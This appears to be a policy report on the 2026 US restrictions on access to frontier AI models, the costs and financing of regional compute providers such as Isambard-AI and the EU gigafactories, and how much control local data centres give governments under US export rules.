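Lutnick relied on two legal powers. The first, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used it before. The second lets the department privately inform a company that it needs a licence for particular exports because they might reach a foreign military-intelligence user. The department often sends similar "is informed" letters to chip exporters about specific customers in China, but Just Security calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented.

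The main legal doubt is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export, since the weights never leave the server. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS told companies that remote use of cloud software is not an export if it transfers no technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that the opinions were still on the BIS website in June 2026. Congress was also considering a Remote Access Security Act to give BIS authority over remote use, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought BIS lacked that authority.

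Mayer Brown also objects that the statute defines controlled technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not identify any such item. It adds that the military-intelligence rules apply only to listed countries, yet Lutnick required licences for foreigners of every nationality. The members of Congress also asked whether he had followed the interagency and public-notice steps that the 2018 act requires before the government controls an emerging technology.

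Legion LegalTech, a customer that employs developers in Canada, asked a judge to overturn the order, arguing that no existing export category covers cloud-hosted models (TechRadar, *'Way out of line': The US government is being sued*). Such a case may limit what the government can do later, but it could not keep the models running in the meantime. Anthropic faced penalties if it waited for a ruling, so it complied within hours while publicly disagreeing. Customers in allied countries also had no contractual remedy, according to Woodward and Rogoyski.

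The scope of the precedent depends on how one reads the letter. On Mayer Brown's narrow reading, BIS was concerned with the hacking abilities of two models. Any American company that sells AI services to foreigners over the internet might need licences on the broad reading. In November 2026 the government regulated remote use on a different legal basis, through a rule on the chips in data centres that serve Chinese companies.

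### GPT-5.6 and the choice of early users

The US government slowed the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 without issuing an order. Two White House bodies, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the science policy office, asked the company to limit the launch while the administration built a system for testing new models. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

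On 26 June OpenAI gave the model to around 20 government-approved organisations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. In *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected to this kind of process as a long-term default, saying it keeps the best tools from users who need them, including "global partners". It cooperated because it thought this was the fastest way to a broad release, which followed on 9 July.

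Nobody lost access to a model they were already using, and the delay lasted 13 days. But an informal request is in some ways harder to contest than an order. Foreign buyers had no licence to apply for, no decision to challenge in court, and no official document showing whether the government or the company had decided who got access first.

In mid-July CNBC reported, citing two unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the Trump administration had begun dictating which companies and other bodies could use the newest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made that decision themselves. A White House official denied that the government approves AI releases by private companies. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House also described participation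 as "voluntary", and links the new arrangement to a government programme called Gold Eagle.

The report and the denial concern slightly different things. A government can leave the date of a general release to the developer and still help decide who gets the model before then. An executive order that Trump signed on 2 June provides for this arrangement.

### The rules in force

Neither Fable 5 nor Mythos 5 has needed an export licence since 30 June, although Lutnick's reservation still stands. The main standing instrument is the June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under it, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of models' hacking abilities to decide which count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before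 releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom they choose together with the government, and later to the general public.

The order rules out using this scheme to create mandatory licensing, but it leaves the departments' existing legal powers intact, so Commerce could still send another letter like the one of 12 June. Companies know this when they decide whether to volunteer. The order mentions American hospitals, banks and utilities that might benefit from early access, but contains no provision for allied governments.

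The details are in a separate framework that the administration discussed with Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and others on 4 August. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish it. The White House finalised the framework that month but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

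In mid-October Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the result a "de facto" licensing system. He considered it an open question whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. That question became pressing for Britain after a hold on its testing in September. A state that wants to negotiate an exception therefore cannot read the rule in question. Some members of Congress want to replace the arrangement with a public one. The proposed FRONTIER Act would put oversight under a civilian-led federal framework, and its co-sponsor Lori Trahan argues that AI governance should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus", as quoted in Nolan (2026), *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*.

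### What influence allies had

The June order made no exception for allies. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but British users lost the model along with everyone else. Good relations with the developer through a respected evaluation body had not earned Britain separate treatment from the developer's home government. Dean Ball, a former Trump official, mocked the administration for favouring sales of advanced chips to China while barring Britain from American models.

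European officials and other allies expressed frustration at their new dependence on decisions in Washington, according to Semafor. The US government, in turn, was concerned that Mythos had gone to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. It had this concern even though South Korea is important to the chip supply chain. A state in that position may have to reassure Washington about its own companies before it can ask for better terms.

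There is little sign that foreign pressure ended the controls. Lutnick said publicly that BIS had reassessed the risk of diversion, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026), and his letters stressed what Anthropic had agreed to do. The pressure that can be traced was mostly American and came from security executives, members of Congress, a customer's lawsuit and Sacks, who warned that restricting access put the country's AI strategy at risk, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). The first exemptions went only to US institutions, which is hard to explain if allied complaints were driving the decision. No official account credits foreign demand or private pressure from allies, though both may have played a part. Foreign demand could have mattered indirectly, since Anthropic was preparing to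 sell shares to the public and an unreliable product is worth less to investors.

The episode is better evidence of how fast access can end than of how much damage a cut-off does. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so probably few organisations depended on it, and any that did could switch to Opus 4.8 or a competitor's model. Losing a model after a year of use, or losing several developers' models at once, would test a state's fallback options much more severely.

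The quick reversal may also be a poor predictor of how long a future order would last. Because Anthropic could not tell foreigners from Americans, the order also hurt American customers, who had the standing and contacts to complain. Greenberg Traurig now advises companies to identify which users are foreign nationals and prepare for similar controls. If developers learn to make that distinction, a future order could leave Americans' access intact. Foreign customers would then lose their most effective allies in Washington, and the government could keep the restriction in place longer with less political opposition.

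## What it takes to build a regional compute provider

Customers who lose a hosted model to an order like the one of June 2026 can switch to an open-weight model only if they have accelerators to run it on. A regional compute provider can supply those accelerators. Building one takes chips, electricity and cooling, capital, networking and software, operating staff, and customers who commit early enough for someone to finance the rest.

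### Chips and power

A new provider has to wait behind other buyers for chips. Woodward and Rogoyski describe material shortages of GPUs and the memory chips used with them. To help European buyers, the European Commission signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm after the EU–US trade deal, according to CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*. A letter of intent is normally a weaker commitment than an order, and it could not exempt a buyer from a US export rule.

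Large orders can also arrive in stages. Isambard-AI, a British public supercomputer in Bristol, began service with 168 GPUs, and the other 5,280 came later (ITPro's *Isambard-AI, the UK’s most powerful and sustainable supercomputer*).

The chips need a grid connection, backup equipment and cooling. Isambard-AI draws 5 megawatts from an existing research centre's supply and cools its chips by piping liquid directly to them, according to ITPro's *Inside Isambard-AI*. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators needs about thirty times as much power, which few existing sites can spare.

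Power and cooling probably delay large projects the most. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that both have lead times of years, and Chatham House thinks energy could plausibly become the main bottleneck for AI by 2030, even in the United States. The Schwarz Group, the German retailer that owns Lidl, plans a 240 MW data centre in Mecklenburg-Vorpommern and expects to reach that capacity only in 2033, if it gets the permits (Hesse 2026, *Deutschland bekommt ein neues KI-Rechenzentrum für 5,6 Milliarden Euro*). Countries with spare energy have an advantage, and the Gulf states use their spare energy to attract American AI campuses.

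A cluster of a few megawatts can avoid much of the wait for power. Funding can also delay a project before power does, as it has with the European Union's largest programme.

### Capital, operation and customers

A provider has to pay for most of its equipment before it earns anything, so it usually needs lenders or investors. They want evidence that somebody will rent the machines, and the easiest evidence is a long contract with a very large customer. The European Commission found that data-centre operators often lease new capacity to Amazon, Microsoft and Google because such contracts bring a faster return, according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026). A regional provider may therefore need these American companies as tenants to finance an alternative to them.

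Governments can instead offer to be the early customer. In *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, Song, Tsukioka and colleagues (2026) advise states to combine their public demand and announce it, since suppliers give priority to countries with strong, coordinated demand. This costs less than building, but only if ministries have work for the machines.

Networking matters most for training, which spreads one model over thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. A slow connection leaves expensive chips idle. Storage also has to be fast enough to supply the chips with data. Isambard-AI, designed by McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods, has two flash-storage systems, the larger holding 20 pebibytes (about 22 million gigabytes).

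The cluster then needs software to divide the machines among users, start their jobs and keep their data apart. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), which pools EU and national money for supercomputers, distinguishes three levels of service in its *Tender Specifications* (2026):

- Managed access to the hardware, for experts who bring their own software.
- A ready-made environment for developing, training and running models.
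- Finished AI services, such as translation or access to a model that the provider has already installed.

Managed hardware may be enough for a university laboratory, but a tax office that loses its AI supplier needs a finished service because it has nobody to install and maintain a model. A provider that offers only accelerators would therefore do little to help most public bodies in an emergency.

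A provider also needs staff to administer the system, repair it and restore it after a failure. EuroHPC JU wants qualified staff inside the EU to do this work at the sites it supports. These staff are easier to find than researchers who train frontier models, but smaller states still have to compete for them with richer employers abroad.

### Costs at three scales

Woodward and Rogoyski give costs for three sizes of project. The power figure for the smallest comes from Isambard-AI.

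| Scale | Cost to build | Power |
|---|---|---|
| National inference cluster | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | About 5 MW for 5,448 GPUs |
| 100,000 accelerators | $3–5 billion | 130–180 MW |
| One-gigawatt site | About $40 billion | 1,000 MW |

The two larger costs are based partly on a consultancy's estimates, but the estimate for 100,000 accelerators agrees well with other evidence. Isambard-AI cost about £41,000 per GPU, including its building and storage. At that rate, 100,000 GPUs would cost £4.1 billion. EuroHPC JU expects a site with 75,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents to cost at least €4–5 billion.

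The gigawatt figure is harder to check. It works out to $40 million per megawatt, compared with $23–28 million for the 100,000-accelerator cluster. More expensive chips might explain the difference. The Schwarz Group's €5.6 billion budget works out to €23 million per megawatt, but such budgets don't always cover the same items.

Most middle powers acting alone can build only at the smallest scale, which is enough to run open-weight models for sensitive government work and critical services. At Isambard-AI's price, £100 million would buy about 2,400 GPUs.

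### Why idle chips are so expensive

Accelerators lose value quickly because newer chips do the same work for less money and electricity. In its *FAQs AI Gigafactories*, EuroHPC JU treats five years as the typical period for writing off such equipment. Since most of the cost is fixed, each idle hour raises the price that the provider has to charge for the hours it sells. If *K* is the yearly cost of the capital, *R* the yearly running cost, *N* the number of accelerators and *u* the share of hours that customers use, then

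cost per accelerator-hour = (*K* + *R*) / (*N* × 8,760 × *u*)

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year.

Isambard-AI cost £225 million to build, and the British government is paying another £75 million to run it for five years, according to TechFinitive's *UK unveils its AI supercomputer*. Spread evenly over those five years, the construction cost (*K*) is £45 million a year and the running cost (*R*) is £15 million a year. If all 5,448 GPUs are in constant use, an hour on one GPU costs £1.26.

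This assumes that the machine is worth nothing after five years, that running costs don't change with use and that the money is interest-free. But a private provider has to pay its lenders and shareholders. The table shows the effect of an 8 percent return, and of newer chips making the machine unsaleable after three years.

| Share of hours used | Five years, no interest | Five years, 8 percent return | Three years, no interest |
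|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | £1.26 | £1.50 | £1.89 |
| 80% | £1.57 | £1.87 | £2.36 |
| 50% | £2.51 | £2.99 | £3.77 |
| 25% | £5.03 | £5.98 | £7.54 |

If customers will pay £2 an hour, a private provider with the costs in the middle column has to sell 75 percent of its hours to break even. If newer chips elsewhere push the price down to £1.50, it has to sell nearly all of them.

Power prices affect the cost of a GPU-hour much less than the share of time the machine is in use. Woodward and Rogoyski put industrial electricity in Europe at roughly double the American price. At an assumed £200 per megawatt-hour, Isambard-AI's 5 MW of power costs about 18 pence per GPU-hour, so halving the price would save about 9 pence. A drop in use from 80 to 50 percent adds 94 pence.

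Falling prices rarely shut a provider down immediately. Once it owns the chips, renting them out at any price above the running cost is better than leaving them idle. It can keep operating this way for years without earning enough to replace them.

A state that wants a fallback needs machines that are available when a cut-off comes, but capacity that stands empty until then is the most expensive kind. The state can instead let researchers or companies use the machines on the condition that critical services may displace them in an emergency. The provider would have to write this condition into its contracts, and customers would probably expect a discount for it.

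### A public supercomputer: Isambard-AI

The University of Bristol runs Isambard-AI, a supercomputer funded by the UK government. The university's article *UK's most powerful supercomputer launches in Bristol* describes it as a key part of the national AI Research Resource. The full machine opened in July 2025. In its first year, it supported around 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 users, according to the university's *One year on, UK's most powerful AI supercomputer is driving breakthroughs*.

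Users apply for a fixed number of GPU-hours. The University of Bristol's *How we built the UK's sovereign AI supercomputing stack* lists grants of up to 10,000 GPU-hours for newcomers, 20,000 for small companies and a million for national science missions. The whole supercomputer delivers 10,000 GPU-hours in less than two hours and a million in about eight days. Companies in the government's £500 million Sovereign AI programme also get dedicated access (University of Bristol's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer*).

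Public ownership gives ministers direct control over how the supercomputer is used. The science department allocates its computing time, and a single call for sovereign AI projects could have filled the machine for a year, according to eeNews Europe's *UK switches on its AI supercomputer*. In a crisis, the department could presumably give computing time to hospitals instead of researchers. But the operators built the system for research, and switching it to round-the-clock public services would take preparation.

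Isambard-AI is much too small to make Britain independent of frontier developers. If each GPU sustained 400 trillion operations a second, the whole machine would need about a year and a half to reach California's legal threshold for a frontier model, 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

It also sends some of its users elsewhere. Simon McIntosh-Smith, who directs the Bristol centre, wants its prices to match or undercut those of commercial clouds without distorting the market. Nvidia's David Hogan compares the machine to an incubator where companies prove their models and then "scale up elsewhere" (TechInformed's *Isambard supercomputer drives real world use case*). Unless Britain has large commercial providers of its own, many of the companies that succeed will probably move to an American cloud.

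The government plans to spend £1 billion to expand the AI Research Resource at least twentyfold by 2030. Twenty machines like Isambard-AI would cost £4.5 billion at the original price. If the starting capacity is roughly one Isambard-AI, the plan depends on computing power getting four or five times cheaper. The government has separately promised up to £750 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh, due in 2027, according to a blog post by Zigzag Digital Associates (2025).

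### A subsidised consortium: the EU's AI gigafactories

The EU wants private consortia to build up to seven "AI gigafactories", each with at least three times the capacity of the German supercomputer JUPITER. EuroHPC JU opened the bidding on 30 July 2026. Each site would open at a reduced size and expand later.

| For each site | Four medium sites | Three large sites |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum at opening, in H100-equivalents | 25,000 | 40,000 |
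| Minimum at full size, in H100-equivalents | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| Minimum power at full size | 120 MW | 150 MW |
| EU money for the opening stage | €100 million | €200 million |
| Possible EU money for expansion | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |

National governments have to at least match the EU's contribution. At their minimum full size, the seven sites would together have 600,000 H100-equivalents, or 3.5 percent of the world total reported by Stanford HAI. That total is growing more than threefold a year.

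EU law allowed construction grants, but EuroHPC JU chose to buy computing time instead. Its payments start when a site opens and continue for five years. Taxpayers therefore don't pay for a site that never opens, but the consortium building it has to finance the construction. The consortium has up to 18 months after signing to get the chips, power and cooling working, which favours bidders that already have a site with a grid connection.

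The EU's contribution cannot exceed 17 percent of what the consortium spends on computing hardware. If national governments only match it, public purchases cover at most about a third of the hardware cost. The consortium has to earn back the rest from other customers, along with the cost of buildings, electricity and staff. EuroHPC JU also expects generous volume discounts, and after the expansion it won't pay more per unit of performance than the price in the consortium's bid.

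Most of the programme's roughly €30 billion is not yet committed. EuroHPC JU hopes for more than €20 billion in private investment, according to *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). The EU has committed about €1 billion, and another €4 billion depends on its next long-term budget. Even so, bidders must submit a binding plan for expanding to full size.

Gigafactory bidders also have to find large customers, and EuroHPC JU allows these to include global cloud companies. These companies may run their part of the site without meeting the sovereignty conditions that apply to the rest. Open Future objects that the companies with enough demand to make a gigafactory viable will probably include those whose dominance the programme is meant to reduce. EuroHPC JU acknowledges the risk of relying on a few customers and asks bidders for a plan, with deadlines, to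 attract more European ones.

Public buyers get a guaranteed share of a site's time, which is worth more in a dispute than a place in an ordinary queue. But if a government wants a single block of capacity to train a big model, the consortium only has to make its best efforts to provide it.

### A private regional cloud: Deutsche Telekom in Munich

Deutsche Telekom opened an AI data centre in Munich in February 2026. By November the first stage was full, and the company announced that it would double the number of chips, bringing the site to 20 MW. Customers including Siemens and Daimler Trucks use the centre to train language models, develop robots and simulate production (Bayerische Staatszeitung).

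The expansion will cost just under €250 million. If it adds about half of the 20 MW, it will cost about €25 million per megawatt, close to the figure for the much larger clusters. *KI-Fabrik ausgebucht* (2026) puts the site's total cost at €1.25 billion, so the first stage cost about four times as much as the second. The first stage probably paid for more than chips.

Bavaria's premier, Markus Söder, praised the project as an investment made without government money. The project suggests that a provider can do without a subsidy when it already sells telecoms services to large industrial companies and adds capacity in stages that those companies can fill. A new provider in a smaller economy would have neither advantage. Even a full data centre may not be profitable, because profit also depends on price.

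Telekom is more cautious about a gigafactory. Bernhard reports in *Ausverkauft* that its chief executive, Tim Höttges, has set conditions for taking part because he expects the EU's terms to leave too much of the capacity unused. Saying so could help him negotiate better terms, but the fact that Telekom's Munich site is sold out doesn't show that he is wrong, because filling its 20 MW is much easier than filling 150 MW.

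### Does subsidised capacity last?

Most of the large figures in this field describe plans.

| Project | Operating in late 2026 | Planned |
|---|---|---|
| British public compute | Isambard-AI (5,448 GPUs) and the smaller Dawn in Cambridge | Edinburgh supercomputer in 2027; at least twenty times the capacity by 2030 |
| EuroHPC JU's public supercomputers | JUPITER (about 24,000 GPUs) and several smaller machines | Alice Recoque in France, 2027 |
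| EU gigafactories | None | Up to seven sites, with at least 220,000 H100-equivalents at opening and 600,000 at full size |
| Deutsche Telekom, Munich | First stage, full | 20 MW in total |
| Schwarz Group | None at the new site | 240 MW by 2033 |

Government subsidies paid for Isambard-AI and JUPITER, which researchers use heavily. But governments have to keep paying, because the equipment becomes commercially obsolete in about five years. Isambard-AI's running budget lasts that long, as do the EU's purchases from each stage of a gigafactory. At $3–5 billion for 100,000 accelerators, replacing them every five years costs an average of $600 million to $1 billion a year. Reusing the building and grid connection would save some of this.

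A change of government can also end a programme before it has built anything. In August 2024 Britain's new Labour government dropped £800 million that its predecessor had promised for the Edinburgh supercomputer, saying the money had never been in the budget. It revived the project in 2025. Such a reversal makes a state less convincing when it hints to a developer that it will soon have its own capacity.

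The gigafactories are already behind schedule. Bidding was to close on 12 November 2026, but in October the Commission extended the deadline to 3 December after receiving no bids (Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026)). The lack of bids proves little by itself, since companies often submit complicated bids at the last moment. EuroHPC JU then extended the deadline for the medium sites to 4 February 2027 so that all member states could complete their budget procedures and commit their money (*Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026)). The public half of the financing, which the EU had designed to reassure private investors, was late.

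Companies are still interested. Nokia, Telia, Nscale, Verda and Skeleton announced a joint Nordic-Baltic bid in November (Stan, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*, 2026). Spain's bid includes Telefónica, the builder ACS, the bank Santander, the AI company Multiverse Computing, a state technology investor and the Catalan government, but it was far from ready two months before the original deadline (Economía Digital, *La candidatura española para la gigafactoría europea de IA*, 2026). Even if selection goes ahead in early 2027, the first sites are unlikely to open before the second half of 2028, so they would give a European government no fallback in a dispute in 2027.

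Depending on one large customer creates a different weakness. Suppose an American cloud company rents 60 percent of a gigafactory for five years. The contract may persuade banks to lend, but European ministries cannot use the rented chips during a dispute unless the contract lets them. If the tenant leaves after five years, the provider loses most of its income just when it needs to buy new chips. The tenant can threaten to leave unless it gets a lower price, so the state may end up subsidising a foreign company's computing costs.

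A subsidy is more likely to create lasting capacity if public bodies keep buying after the first contract and no tenant is large enough to ruin the provider by leaving. This suggests building smaller sites and expanding them as customers arrive, as in Munich. Such sites would be too small to train a frontier model, but they could run open-weight models for essential services, and a state could afford to replace their chips.

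## How much control a local data centre gives

A government that builds or attracts a data centre to protect itself against being cut off from computing power needs to know who else can shut the data centre down. A ministry can be almost as exposed using a data centre in its own capital as using one in Virginia, because foreign companies may own the site and run the machines, and most of the chips come from one American designer.

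### Territory, provider and chip vendor

Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, break "compute sovereignty" down into three levels:

- Territory: how much AI computing power a country has within its borders.
- Provider: the nationality of the companies that own the data centres.
- Chip vendor: the nationality of the companies whose accelerators power them.

Deutsche Telekom's Munich site gives Germany the territory and provider levels, but its chips come from Nvidia.

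A state can enforce its laws on a data centre in its territory because its courts and police can reach the hardware. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) argues that host states are better placed than others to impose rules on AI, for instance by requiring checks when a developer brings data and algorithms to a data centre. But this is mostly a power to forbid, since a state can close a foreign company's data centre much more easily than it can make the company keep serving a ministry.

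The researchers counted cloud regions to see which countries have each level, and recorded which accelerators each region offered. A cloud region is a cluster of connected data centres that customers can choose to run their work in. The 2024 study was the earlier stage of the Oxford group's count of AI hubs. The group later added three European providers, Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud, and ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports the later figures.

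| | Census of October 2023 | Later census |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers | 6 | 9, with about 70% of the market |
| Cloud regions | 187 | 225 |
| Regions with AI accelerators | 101 | 132 |
| Countries with such regions | 30 | 33 |
| In the United States | 22 | 26 |
| In China | 27 | 22 |
| In the European Union | 11 | 27 |

In the later census, 24 of the 33 countries had chips suitable for training, and the other nine had only inference chips. American companies ran 87 AI regions, at least 61 of them abroad, since the United States had only 26. At the provider level, only the United States, China and a handful of European countries had any sovereignty.

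The table is a poor guide to growth. The 2023 census left out custom chips such as Google's TPUs. It also found GPUs in Argentina, Chile and Peru, while the later census found that Brazil was the only South American country with AI regions. A change in what counted as an AI accelerator could explain this better than three countries losing their hardware.

Both censuses also count a region with a few dozen accelerators the same as one with tens of thousands. *The geography of AI compute*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, acknowledges this as the method's main limitation. Cloud companies keep the number of accelerators in each region secret. The ten experts Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed generally agreed that American regions probably had more GPUs of any given type than regions elsewhere, so compute is probably distributed more unequally than the counts suggest.

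The value of projects gives a better idea of their scale than the number does. The American-run projects that Richardson and colleagues found abroad made up 18 percent of the total by number but 48 percent by value. Among projects with reported AI uses, they made up 27 percent by number and 56 percent by value. The researchers could not identify an operator for 36 percent of the total value. If the American share of those projects is the same as for the rest, American-run projects account for about three-quarters of the total value. The data end in 2024 and include planned projects, so some of this capacity may never open.

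Neither method provides much information about the providers that governments are now subsidising. The census omits small local clouds, private clusters and public supercomputers such as Isambard-AI. A country with no cloud region in the census could still run a few critical services on its own cluster.

### Who could stop a health ministry's AI?

Suppose a health ministry uses a closed frontier AI model to summarise patient records for hospital doctors. An American cloud company supplies the model and rents the ministry accelerators in the country's capital. Several parties could interrupt the service, some much faster than others.

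A cloud company's administrators can suspend a ministry's account from another continent. The government could send police to take over the data centre, but it would not have the passwords or the software that manages the machines, so restoring the service could take longer than the dispute.

If the company holds the encryption keys, it can read the records or lock the ministry out of them. Stanford HAI describes a Microsoft product that lets customers keep the keys outside Microsoft's cloud and withdraw Microsoft's access at any time. This protects patients' privacy but does not keep the service running.

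Software updates give suppliers a slower form of control. Accelerators need drivers, and the cloud needs management software and security fixes. If a supplier stopped providing these, the ministry would still receive its summaries the next morning. But as security flaws accumulated, it would have to choose between putting patient records at risk and shutting the system down. Software that regularly checks for a valid licence could stop working sooner.

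The chips can keep working for years without help from their vendor. But machines fail and demand grows, so a ministry that cannot buy replacements will meet less of that demand over time. Either Nvidia or the US government can block the sale of new chips.

The last dependency is the model. The developer or the US government can withdraw a closed model immediately, as happened in June 2026. An open-weight model's licence may limit what the ministry can lawfully do with it, but nobody can remotely delete the ministry's copy.

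The ministry could change who controls these parts by choosing a different arrangement.

| What the service needs | American company's local data centre | Local company using American cloud software | State-run cluster with an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily operation | American company, under US orders | Local company | The state |
| Encryption keys | American company or ministry | Local company or ministry | Ministry |
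| Software updates | American company | American software supplier | Chip vendor and other software suppliers |
| Replacement chips | Chip vendor or US government | Chip vendor or US government | Chip vendor or US government |
| The model | Developer or US government, if closed | Developer or US government, if closed | Nobody can take back the copy |

Even the state-run cluster depends on foreign suppliers, but those suppliers would need months or years to stop it. A cluster that can run for two years without outside help would be a good fallback in a dispute as short as the one in June 2026, but a much weaker one if the suppliers withdrew permanently.

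### The legal reach of a provider's home state

International law allows a state to claim authority over conduct on its territory and over its own nationals abroad, including companies. Germany and the United States can therefore both claim authority over an American company's operation of a data centre in Frankfurt. Richardson and colleagues stress that a legal claim does not guarantee control, which also depends on enforcement, the company's cooperation and agreements between the governments.

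The United States and China both have laws that make their companies hand over data to the authorities wherever it is stored. Under the American law, the CLOUD Act of 2018, law enforcement can make an American company produce data stored in Frankfurt, Amsterdam or Singapore, even if European privacy law forbids the transfer. SiliconANGLE (2026) calls the choice of a European region "a geographic preference". The law applies to data in a company's possession, custody or control, so its reach depends heavily on who runs the system and holds the encryption keys.

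Sanctions and export controls can cut off the ministry's service, which an order to produce data does not do. A company that would go to court to resist a request for records may still have to obey an order to suspend a customer.

### What cloud companies sell as sovereignty

American cloud companies have designed products to address these worries. Stanford HAI's review, by Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, found that the main products often change how a customer depends on the suppliers without ending that dependence.

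The cloud offers come in three types. In the cheapest to adopt, the American company still owns and runs the cloud, but adds technical controls that keep data in the country and limit who can see it. Microsoft and AWS, Amazon's cloud division, have promised to challenge in court any order to suspend their services in Europe, and to pay compensation if they disclose data in breach of EU privacy law. The reviewers read these promises as an admission that the technical controls leave customers exposed to American law.

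In the second type, a local company runs American cloud technology. In France, the defence company Thales owns most of S3NS, which uses Google's technology, while Bleu, a joint venture of French companies, uses Microsoft's. Both are seeking SecNumCloud, the highest French security qualification for clouds. A French company controls the data, so US authorities have no American operator they can order to hand it over. But the French company still needs new versions of the American software.

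AWS's European Sovereign Cloud is a partial version of this arrangement. Staff who live in the EU run it separately from Amazon's other systems, but Amazon owns it through German subsidiaries. Stanford HAI therefore considers its legal protection narrower than that of the French ventures.

The most isolated clouds have no connection to the supplier's global network, and some have none to the internet. Local staff with security clearance run them, mainly for defence and intelligence agencies. These clouds can keep working if the supplier shuts down its other services, although the reviewers report doubts about how isolated some of them really are.

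Nvidia has led or supported "AI factories", complete computing sites built around its chips, in at least 25 countries, often with a national telecoms company as operator. These sites can free a government from American cloud companies, but they also tie it more closely to Nvidia, because moving to a rival's chips means rewriting a lot of code. Sovereign AI brings Nvidia about $30 billion, or 14 percent of its revenue. OpenAI offers local hosting and adaptation, but customers cannot inspect or modify the underlying models.

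These products are evidence that buyers have some bargaining power. According to Stanford HAI, American cloud companies expanded them to keep their access to foreign markets, even though they are more expensive and complicated to run. European customers got local staff, control of their keys and a promise of legal resistance without having to leave their American providers. These concessions came from companies and don't commit the US government to anything.

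### Export controls follow the chip

US export controls can still restrict a data centre after a local cloud company replaces an American one, because the controls can apply to goods as well as companies. American chips remain subject to them after sale, as do many chips that foreign factories make with American technology. A later owner may need a US licence to resell the chips, or even to transfer them to someone in the same country.

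On 19 November 2026 the US government extended this to a data centre's choice of customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires suppliers to have a licence to send advanced AI chips to any data centre they know will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is in one of these places, so a Chinese group's subsidiary in Singapore counts as Chinese.

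Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so about 760 H100s, or a seventh of Isambard-AI, would reach the threshold. Fewer chips are needed if they are newer. Sites that share their work over a network count as one, so a provider can't avoid the threshold by splitting a large Chinese contract between linked buildings.

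The licence requirement applies even if a data centre takes on such customers after buying its chips, and even if its current owner took no part in the original purchase. Providers that already served them above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. BIS decides licence applications case by case. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media.

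Operators had little warning of the deadline. Guidance dated 31 May from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) had not required genuine data-centre operators to stop their existing activities if they otherwise complied with the regulations. Morrison Foerster calls some of the new rule's assertions about the legality of earlier deployments "contestable".

A regional provider with Chinese customers must now keep them below the threshold, apply for a licence or turn business away. It must also investigate who owns its customers. Suppose it sells 80 percent of its available hours, with 30 percent going to Chinese companies and 50 percent to other customers. If the Chinese companies leave and nobody replaces them, the cost of each hour it still sells rises by 60 percent. For a provider that serves only its own country's ministries and local firms, this part of the rule adds little beyond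 paperwork.

BIS applies a broader restriction to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because it considers the risk of diversion to China too high there. Advanced AI chips for these countries now require a licence whoever the customer is. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the supplier reports the transaction. A Brazilian provider may therefore wait for a licence while an American cloud company imports the same chips to a site nearby. The restriction makes it harder for these countries to move from hosting AI computing to owning it.

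BIS also threatened governments that tolerate evasion with consequences such as import restrictions, new chip licence requirements and a worse status in the American export-control system. Host governments thus have reason to police their providers' customers on Washington's behalf. States that hoped to host both American and Chinese business in their data centres, and to play the two sides against each other, now have less freedom to do so.

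The rule also formally rescinded the unenforced AI Diffusion rule, including its export category for model weights.

### How "sovereign" projects depend on American companies

*The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), tracks government-backed AI projects that involve substantial public investment in domestic computing, models or data. In August 2026 it listed 184 projects, 59 percent of them for infrastructure. Just over three-fifths of all the projects disclosed a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those, or about half of the total, had a known American partner. Nvidia supplied the GPUs for 45 percent of the infrastructure projects.

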